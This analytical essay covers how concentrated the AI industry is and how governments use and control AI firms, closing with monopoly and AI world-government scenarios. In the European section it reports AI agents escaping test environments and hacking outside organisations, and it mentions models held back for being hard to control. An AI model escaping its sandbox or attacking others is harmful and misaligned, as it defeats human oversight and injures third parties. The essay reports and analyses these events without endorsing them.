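It is less certain whether large firms keep their advantage as they grow further. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) proves that in an economy of machine-run firms, this depends on a single number that measures the machines' returns to scale. If the number is below 1, firms with reasonable average costs cannot grow beyond a fixed size, however large the market. If it is above 1, production concentrates in very large firms as the market grows, and these firms need almost no human input relative to their size. The theorem cannot establish whether the number is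 above or below 1 for real AI companies.

### Scarce chips and users' data

Developers also compete for chips and electricity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not meet demand. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Scarce chips tend to go to firms that can promise billions of dollars in advance. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay its rival xAI, now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another.

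That deal appears in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also works out how quickly the two leading developers could absorb the world's supply. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of it and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Then

their share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. They could not keep growing at that rate for much longer, because their growth would then depend on how many chips the world could make.

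A chip shortage also protects rivals. A developer without enough chips to serve every customer has to turn some away or raise its price, and another supplier can then take that business. So a shortage is more likely to leave several large firms than one.

Data from users is a weaker advantage than it appears. The owner of a popular model can train on more records of what people asked for and which answers they corrected. But in an example from *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a software company that customises Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, keeps the test results and customer feedback for itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* calls the leading developers' advantage in training data largely illusory, because most of the text comes from the public internet. This seems right for text but much less so for records of AI agents doing paid work, which are not publicly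 available.

### Copying, hiring and capital

A developer that cannot afford the leaders' research can train its own model on answers from the leaders' models, which AI researchers loosely call distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this and other kinds of copying could make up for having a tenth of the compute. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

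Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helps followers most. When researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8 per cent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold.

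Followers can also reconstruct a discovery from what the leader publishes, or hire the people who made it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leaders can also gain ideas and researchers from followers. Junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, so the richer companies can usually hire the people they want.

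Capital has done more than copying to change which AI companies lead the industry. In August 2025, OpenAI had annualised revenue of $13 billion and Anthropic was well behind. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026, Anthropic had reached $65 billion and OpenAI just over $40 billion. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Still, OpenAI lost its revenue lead despite ChatGPT's large head start with the public.

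Google, Meta and SpaceX can also fund AI from their other businesses, but those funds are limited. Epoch AI projected in June that investment by the five largest cloud and data-centre companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would mean more borrowing.

### Shares at each stage of production

The table gives rough values of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each stage. A value above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

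| Stage | Largest shares | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | TSMC 72.5%, by revenue, mid-2026 | 5,300 |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia roughly 60%, by computing power, start of 2026 | At least 3,600 |
| Owning AI chips | Five firms 71%, end of 2025 | 1,100–1,700 |
| Supplying language models | OpenAI 34%, top four 81%, early 2026 | 2,100 |
| Applications | No comparable shares | – |

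Chip-making is by far the most concentrated part of the AI industry, and it is becoming more so. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, reached a record market share of 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share was 68 per cent in early 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*, which uses a slightly different count. These figures include older kinds of chip, so TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is higher still. It makes those chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

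Nvidia faces more competition in chip design. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter's total. All AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. Regardless of how the other three companies' combined 36 per cent was split, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would probably stay below 1,800, the level above which US merger guidelines consider a market highly concentrated.

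OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Together they used about 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million in operation. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so outsiders can't be sure which company used the most.

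The market for language models has become much less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the concentration index fell by 54 per cent in three years, from 4,558 to about 2,100, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent and the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 per cent in 18 months. The paper describes the market as moderately concentrated, which matches the American guidelines of 2010, but the 2023 guidelines classify a market with that score as highly concentrated.

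Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $105 billion a year of the nearly $200 billion in revenue for all generative AI, according to estimates used by You and Bye. Their two shares add about 1,450 points to the concentration index. If the market includes only companies whose main business is developing models, it is close to a duopoly, with an index above 5,000, because each of the others had revenue below $1 billion a year when last reported. To choose between these market definitions, a regulator would have to decide whether Google's models, which it sells alongside its other products, compete with Claude, and they plainly do.

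A single concentration index for applications would mean little, since a legal research tool does not compete with a coding assistant. It matters more whether application companies can survive competition from their own suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents directly to customers, competing with companies that build coding tools on their models. One of those companies, Cursor, now also uses compute at a SpaceX data centre.

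The companies are also less independent than one would expect from their separate shares. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which all develop their own models. The first SpaceX data centre it rented has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

### The lead in 2026 and the open-weight gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. By this measure, OpenAI led at the start of 2026. Google overtook it on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI regained the lead on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro and still held it in late May. Until April the leads were about one point. GPT-5.5 Pro then extended OpenAI's lead to about 2.7 points, but the range of uncertainty for each score was around ten points, so even that lead may not be real.

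On a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, though only selected users could run it. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI above Google's latest, Gemini 4 Neon. Three companies therefore led at some point in the year, which would be surprising if the market had already tipped towards one company.

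The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months between January and May, according to Epoch AI. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. A British government institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These tests are too different to show whether the overall gap has widened since May.

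Measuring the gap in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the best open model matched a closed one from 3.4 months earlier. But the open model scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a recurring cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others copy it, so an average taken just before a jump makes the gap look small.

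Open models limit what a closed supplier can charge. A hospital that can run last winter's best open model on rented chips will pay extra for a new closed model only if the new one reads scans better. But this limit lasts only while someone keeps releasing good open models, which companies do for their own reasons. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, has moved towards closed ones, though it says it may eventually open its new models. Baidu, in China, has moved from closed models towards open ones.

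### Prices and switching

Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Much of this decline reflects better chips and software, and even a monopolist would pass on some of the savings. Comparing suppliers shows the effect of competition more clearly. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open model cost about 15 per cent less than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 per cent less.

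*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that a model that cost twice as much to train sold for about 35 per cent more. Suppliers seem to recover higher training costs mainly by having more users. This is good for customers, but means that a new supplier must attract a great many of them before it can cover its costs.

The best evidence on how customers choose models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that a new model gained most of its users within weeks and that many applications used several models at once. Some releases took customers from rivals, while others mainly attracted new users. Fradkin concluded that models differ enough for suppliers to keep some power over prices even as the technology advances quickly.

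OpenRouter data probably overstates how easy switching usually is. Its customers have chosen a service designed for switching, and most people who use Claude do not use it through OpenRouter.

### The United States, China and other countries

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. The revenue gap is much wider. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

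Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of large AI clusters and China 15 per cent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese companies have reasons to conceal what they own.

Individual sites are easier to measure, because satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. The table sets Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, beside SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, using the separate estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026):

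| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Computing power per MW | 476 | 1,175 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 but 18 per cent of its electrical capacity. China can build power stations quickly, but each megawatt at Horinger supports less than half as much computing as one at Colossus 2. The difference in size may be greater than the table shows, because another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts.

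Memory is the main bottleneck for Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Its lead in total computing power, the product of the two, would still be roughly 100-fold in 2028, down from 200-fold in 2026. China also gets computing power by buying foreign chips, smuggling some and renting others abroad.

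No other country has a developer close to the leaders. Mistral, the best-known European one, had revenue of less than $1 billion a year when last reported. But several countries make parts or equipment that the leaders cannot do without. Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, the Netherlands has the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea has two of the three main suppliers of high-speed memory, which now accounts for 63 per cent of the component cost of an AI chip. None of these countries could run a modern AI industry alone, but each could delay everyone else's by withholding supplies, so the world economy has more than two centres of power in AI.

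### AI that speeds up its owner's research

The forces that keep followers close to the leader all operate at roughly the speed of human researchers. If the leader used its own AI to do most of its research, it might improve faster than anyone could copy it.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In a securities filing in October, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, though this does not mean that discoveries increased 45-fold. OpenAI also relies on AI this way. Epoch AI found that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers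 pay, was doubling roughly every month.

A simple calculation shows when a lead would last. Suppose that for every month of lead, better AI adds a months to it over the next year, while copying removes r months. Then

next year's lead = this year's lead × (1 + a − r)

If a is 0.3 and r is 0.5, a four-month lead shrinks to 3.2 months in a year. If the leader stops selling its best model, so that nobody can distil it, r might fall to 0.1. The lead then grows to 4.8 months in a year and 10 months in five years. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured a or r. The market tips when a is larger than r, so secrecy could tip it even if research became no faster. If AI did speed up the whole field, a ten-month lead might equal several years of progress at today's pace.

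Research also needs chips, which limits how large a lead can be. AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, so a thousand automated researchers without chips for experiments would mostly be idle. As long as Google has as much compute as any other developer, a rival with better AI would need that advantage to outweigh Google's compute.

Secrecy is already a real possibility. In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Their reason was safety, because the models had been hard to control in tests, but the effect on competitors would be the same as if the motive were commercial. (Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.)

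A company that withholds its models loses revenue that would help buy its next round of chips. If it sold nothing, it would have to persuade investors to cover tens of billions of dollars a year. A company could avoid most of that loss by selling last year's model and keeping this year's for its own use, provided no rival offered anything better than the older model.

### Signs that one firm is pulling away

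A long lead would be weak evidence that the market is tipping towards one firm if the leader had more chips, because a rival with enough money could buy chips too. A developer that kept pulling away from others with as much compute would be much stronger evidence, since its own AI would then be the most likely explanation. A shortage caused the 30 per cent rise in the price of renting chips in 2026, so the rise is not a sign of an AI monopoly. A better sign would be a supplier raising the price of the same model while its chips got cheaper, and keeping customers who used to switch suppliers.

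An open-weight lag of more than a year behind the best closed models across many kinds of task would also be a warning, especially if Chinese developers had stopped releasing their best models. Comparisons of released models would miss a lead that existed only inside a company, but the way the company divided its compute might reveal it. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. If a leading developer began moving chips back to research despite unmet demand, it would presumably have found a more valuable use for them than serving customers.

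## What governments have done with AI and to AI companies

Market shares can show which AI company is ahead, but not whether it could defy a government. Anthropic kept its two most powerful models off the market from 12 June to 1 July 2026 on the orders of the United States government.

Governments also use AI, for example to recognise faces in a crowd or find false tax returns. A state can get much better at this, and can give AI companies orders, without planning the economy. Its police may use face recognition and its commerce ministry may ban a model while prices still determine how steel is divided between shipyards and railways. But both powers would help a planner, who needs accurate information about factories and a way to make companies obey.

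### Face recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI strengthens a government comes from purchases by the Chinese police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It matches these with nearly 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 from public security agencies to face-recognition companies, and with those companies' registrations of new software. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

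Local police in China bought more AI software in the three months after unrest. These purchases alone don't show whether the software works, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most. To test whether it does, Beraja and colleagues used weather such as thunderstorms, which can affect whether a city joins protests happening elsewhere in the country but has nothing to do with what its police have bought. They compared how strongly this weather affected unrest in places with more and less police AI.

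Where police had an average amount of AI, a rise of one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) in weather favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by more than half, but cameras alone made no measurable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks did not reduce unrest, so the result probably does not come from some cities being better run.

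The plausible range for the estimate runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Because police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, some unmeasured difference between cities could still explain part of the effect.

The companies benefited too. In the two years after its first police contract from an area with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the contracts help by providing both income and police data, and that software trained on data from police cameras may also be useful to shops. They acknowledge that most of the new products were small advances, and they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability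 or that repression is the main source of its innovation.

Like the American military's purchases of early chips, police purchases of software can speed up one industry without anyone planning the others.

### Invoices that check each other

Tax collection is closer to a planner's work, because it requires knowing what factories buy and sell. China charged most companies a value-added tax of 17 per cent on their sales minus the cost of their materials. A mill with sales of 1 million yuan and materials costing 600,000 owed 68,000. If it forged receipts for another 300,000 of materials, its bill fell to 17,000. To catch the forgery, officials had to find the supplier's paper copy of the receipt by hand.

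From 2001 a computer printed an encrypted code on each invoice and sent the details to a national database. Tax officials identified 11,952 suspected fraudulent invoices in January 2001 and 1,475 in December. *Technological Adoption and Taxation* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares industries that had more to gain from forgery with those that had less, and estimates that the system produced 13.7 per cent of the growth in value-added tax between 1998 and 2007.

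The system does not depend on honesty. The buyer wants a high figure on the invoice, because he deducts it from his sales, and the seller wants a low one, because she pays tax on it. Gosplan had no such check, since a factory manager and his ministry both gained by understating what the factory could make. A planner could use the tax office's method to check goods that change hands, but not to discover that a mill could have made 20,000 more tonnes of steel, because invoices don't record unused capacity.

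*The impact of big data tax administration on local fiscal revenue* (Wang, Li and Zhang, 2025) found that later versions of the system also raised revenue across 290 cities, with larger effects where city finances were less transparent. *Tax administration digitization and corporate tax avoidance* (Su, 2025) found less tax avoidance among 2,032 listed companies.

The current version of China's Golden Tax System can compare a factory's declared output with its electricity use, customs records and bank accounts. Bloomberg Government's *How AI Powers China's Golden Tax System, Audits, Transfer Pricing* (2026), by a tax adviser in Shanghai, describes reports that list 25 to 40 possible problems at each company, only a few of which turn out to matter. Someone has to sort through them, and tax departments planned to hire 25,000 people in 2026. So far, AI has made tax officials more effective without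 replacing them.

The United States government uses AI widely too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses across federal agencies, of which 445 are "high-impact". The count does not measure how well these uses work.

### What people hide from a repressive state

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn dictators' desire to centralize information from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, replies that fear and censorship make that information unreliable. A ruler who punishes critics will hear less criticism, and may not find out how angry people are until they protest in the streets.

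Farrell relies on a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who applied a Chinese company's political-sensitivity model to 10 million posts from the social network Weibo. A model trained on such posts learns what people dare to write after decades of censorship, which is a poor guide to what they would write in a crisis. Training the model on many more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China's censors do not control, improved it significantly. The summary of a later version of Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises.

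Foreign data are an imperfect substitute for data from inside China. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) points out that people there use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear abroad, so platforms still need human censors for doubtful cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, has reason to hope that the system fails, but he also says that nobody knows whether AI has reduced the cost of public security.

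Screening a population for rare threats also produces many false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and looks for the one person in 10,000 who is a real threat to the regime. Among a million people, it would find 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about 1 per cent of the people it flagged would be threats. If the system were made less sensitive, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real threats.

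They go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If better AI cut false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, about half the people it flagged would be real threats. They argue more convincingly that citizens change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and that officials distort the data to suit themselves. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to protest about their frozen savings.

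Economic figures have the same problem. According to *Juking the Stats*, a study of Chinese statistics, leaders judge local officials by growth figures that those officials help produce. The study finds that reported growth diverges more from electricity use, which is harder to fake, when provincial leaders are changing jobs.

Rulers have some ways to learn about hidden discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that elections with limited competition can reveal discontent in a controlled way. This better information may then allow a ruler to use more repression. Private opinion polls can also reveal discontent.

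The evidence on censorship is consistent with the results on face recognition. A camera compares a face with a photograph on file, and most people cannot change their face, whereas a censor has to guess what people would say if they were less afraid. Electricity meter readings, like faces, are hard to disguise, but managers can hide problems in their reports to an economic planner, much as people hide their political opinions. Shoppers have little reason to hide that they want a coat, so a repressive government might know more about demand for coats than about its own public support.

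### American stakes, bans and licences

In August 2025 the United States government acquired 9.9 per cent of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, paying with grants it had already awarded to the company. It made several other unusual deals that year:

| Company | What the government got | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of shares | Little: it has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters |
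| US Steel | One "golden share", for approving a Japanese takeover | Plant closures and moving production abroad |
| MP Materials (rare-earth metals) | About 15% of shares | Output, through a guaranteed minimum price and promised purchases |
| Nvidia | A promised 15% of revenue from certain chip sales to China | Whether those sales can happen |

The US government's smallest stake, its golden share in US Steel, gives it the most control. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop sending steel to its plant in Granite City, Illinois, for processing. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the company dropped the plan after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned that the government would use its golden share. Overruling a company on where it sends steel is closer to central planning than owning a tenth of Intel is. Larger public stakes in AI developers, or nationalising them, remain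 proposals.

Government control over AI models came later and did not involve taking shares in companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to a Lawfare analysis from October. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing, and argues that courts would quickly block a licensing system without a basis in statute.

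On 12 June the Commerce Department used another existing statute to apply export controls to Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. A company that sells access over the internet cannot easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreigners may force it to withdraw the model from everyone.

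Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying this should not become "the long-term default". In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but kept it secret.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the treatment of OpenAI as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached the same conclusion from the right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later reached it from the left. They seem correct that companies now have to behave as if they needed a licence. The order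 is formally voluntary, but a developer that refuses early access knows that the government can use export controls instead.

An ordinary licensing system has published conditions, deadlines and a way to appeal, but Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The lack of rules gives officials more freedom to reward and punish. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the Anthropic ban had more to do with a feud than with danger. Earlier in 2026, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then named it a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the dispute went to two federal courts. The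 timing fits Transformer's explanation but does not prove it, and the treatment of OpenAI counts against it.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that controls whether AI companies can earn revenue can demand other things in return, including limits on what the models say. Even a fair reviewer would affect competition, because a lead in AI may last only weeks, and a company that loses nineteen days of sales could lose most of the benefit of being ahead.

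### European inquiries

The European Union has clearer rules but has used them much less. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of annual turnover. At July's sales rates, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion for Anthropic and $1.2 billion for OpenAI. Either company could probably survive such a fine, but losing access to the European market would hurt more.

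That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission asked both companies for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first enforcement test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still studying the answers on 6 December, and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

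The law exempts research, so it may not cover what happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree on this point. The Commission could argue that a company whose agents hack outsiders has failed to assess its risks properly. If the exemption applies, European regulators will have little power over models that companies keep for internal use.

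### China's plans for AI

China has the most ambitious policy for using AI across its economy. Under the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, the government wants the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but it does not make clear what the percentages measure. The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

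China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 emphasizes economic self-reliance. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Modern Chinese plans work differently from those of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. Some targets are binding, such as those for pollution, but growth targets are only expectations, and the same recommendations keep the market's "decisive role" in allocating resources.

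The Chinese government pushes harder on chips. In 2024 it created a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and the *Financial Times* reported that some local governments were halving the electricity bills of data centres that did so. These measures have given Chinese chipmakers customers, but the companies still supply far fewer chips than Nvidia, and their chips perform far worse.

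Local governments in China can follow Beijing's signals too eagerly. In July 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Each province's officials have reason to build what Beijing has praised, even if the country ends up with too much of it.

China also controls what AI companies release. Since 2022, large platforms whose recommendation systems could influence public opinion have had to register details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Major changes can lead to a security review, and similar rules cover generative AI. These rules are public, unlike the American framework, but they give officials a say over political content, which no American rule does.

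In China, Alibaba founder Jack Ma predicted in 2016 that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades because data would make the market's invisible hand visible. In 2017, the economists Binbin Wang and Xiaoyan Li proposed a "plan-oriented market economy", in which data from online platforms would guide planning while companies went on competing. Ma, Wang and Li offered no test of whether planners with the data would allocate capital better.

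Official policy has taken a different direction. In 2020 the government listed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and it has encouraged exchanges where companies can trade it. This policy treats data as a good to be traded, not as a means of replacing markets with central planning. The state already had considerable power over companies without such planning. After Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, they halted the share sale of his company Ant Group, and he disappeared from public view for months.

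### What governments need from AI companies

Governments rely on private companies for both advanced AI models and computing power. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It needed Anthropic's permission to use Claude, which it would not have needed for an equally good model of its own. In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, companies' share of the computing power of large AI clusters rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. El Capitan, the American government's most powerful supercomputer, has about 44,000 AI chips and roughly 4 per cent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2.

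Governments also struggle to hire the people who could replace these suppliers. Ordinary civil-service pay in the United States is capped just below $200,000 a year, far less than even junior scientists earn at OpenAI and Anthropic. A state could seize a company's chips and models but would find it harder to make the researchers stay.

China's government depends on companies too, though it has more ways to command them. Alibaba helped build the health-code system. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) examines an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sold commercially. The state also needs foreign suppliers. In January 2026, despite its campaign for domestic chips, it approved a first batch of Nvidia H200 imports, according to Reuters.

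Companies can use this dependence to bargain. In April 2025 the American government blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, who allowed the sales in July and announced the 15 per cent payment in August. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Nvidia said later that month that the government had issued no rule requiring the payment. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

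Companies also lobby to stop governments from building their own systems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* gives the example of tax software, whose makers profit from complicated tax forms and have fought efforts to simplify filing. The US Internal Revenue Service opened its own free filing service in 2024 and closed it after two filing seasons. AI companies have more money to spend on politics than tax software makers do. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

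This dependence could deepen if AI takes over most human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments would then get much of their revenue from AI systems and the profits they generate, and would have less reason to invest in their citizens or listen to them. It compares this with states that live on oil income. The comparison leaves open whether the state or the companies would be in charge. Most large oil-producing states own their oil, whereas a government that relied on taxes from two AI companies might not dare to upset them.

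### Why a ban is easier than a plan

Governments have blocked or delayed AI companies' sales of models, taken shares in chipmakers and shaped an industry by buying its products. None has used AI to decide what a whole economy should make. Stopping a company takes much less knowledge than directing one. An official can ban Claude Fable 5 without knowing how any customer uses it. To divide its compute among hospitals, banks and shipyards, the official would have to compare what each could do with another hour of compute.

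The restricted release of GPT-5.6 came closest to that kind of choice, because federal officials vetted the organisations that could use it first. But they judged whether each customer was safe, not whether a hospital needed the model more than a shipyard did. China's directions to data centres go further because they determine which chips a buyer may choose, but the buyer still decides what to compute.

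These cases are good evidence that governments could restrain a private AI monopoly, at least while the company's staff and data centres are within reach of the law. They are much weaker evidence that states will end up running AI economies. The American cases cover little more than a year under one president, and officials reversed some of the most dramatic decisions within weeks or months. Journalists are also more likely to report an intervention than a model going on sale without interference.

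Even a complete takeover may not last. The United States government took control of the country's railways in December 1917 and its telephone system the following summer. It had returned both to private control by March 1920, although someone writing at the end of 1918 could reasonably have expected public control of large networks to spread.

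## Scenarios for monopoly, many competing powers and state direction

When the American government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June 2026, the company could not refuse, because governments, unlike companies, have police and soldiers. Scenarios for transformative AI describe what would happen if AI could do the work of the police, the soldiers and nearly everyone else. They rely on a series of inferences about events that nobody has observed, and the more steps a scenario has, the easier it is to overestimate its likelihood. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only about a 33 per cent chance of happening.

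### From a leading firm to a single world power

In the usual scenario for an AI monopoly, a company uses its AI to advance its own research faster than rivals can copy the results. The company soon earns more by using its best AI than by selling it, so it expands into drug design, then law, then steel. Managers or AI systems inside the company allocate compute and materials by budget. Its owners receive most of the income. Everyone else receives what the company pays for land, ore and the remaining human work, plus whatever the government can tax and redistribute.

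*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, asks whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end up governing the world. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeys. If the AI quickly designed successors far more capable than people, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought calls this speculative and thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help.

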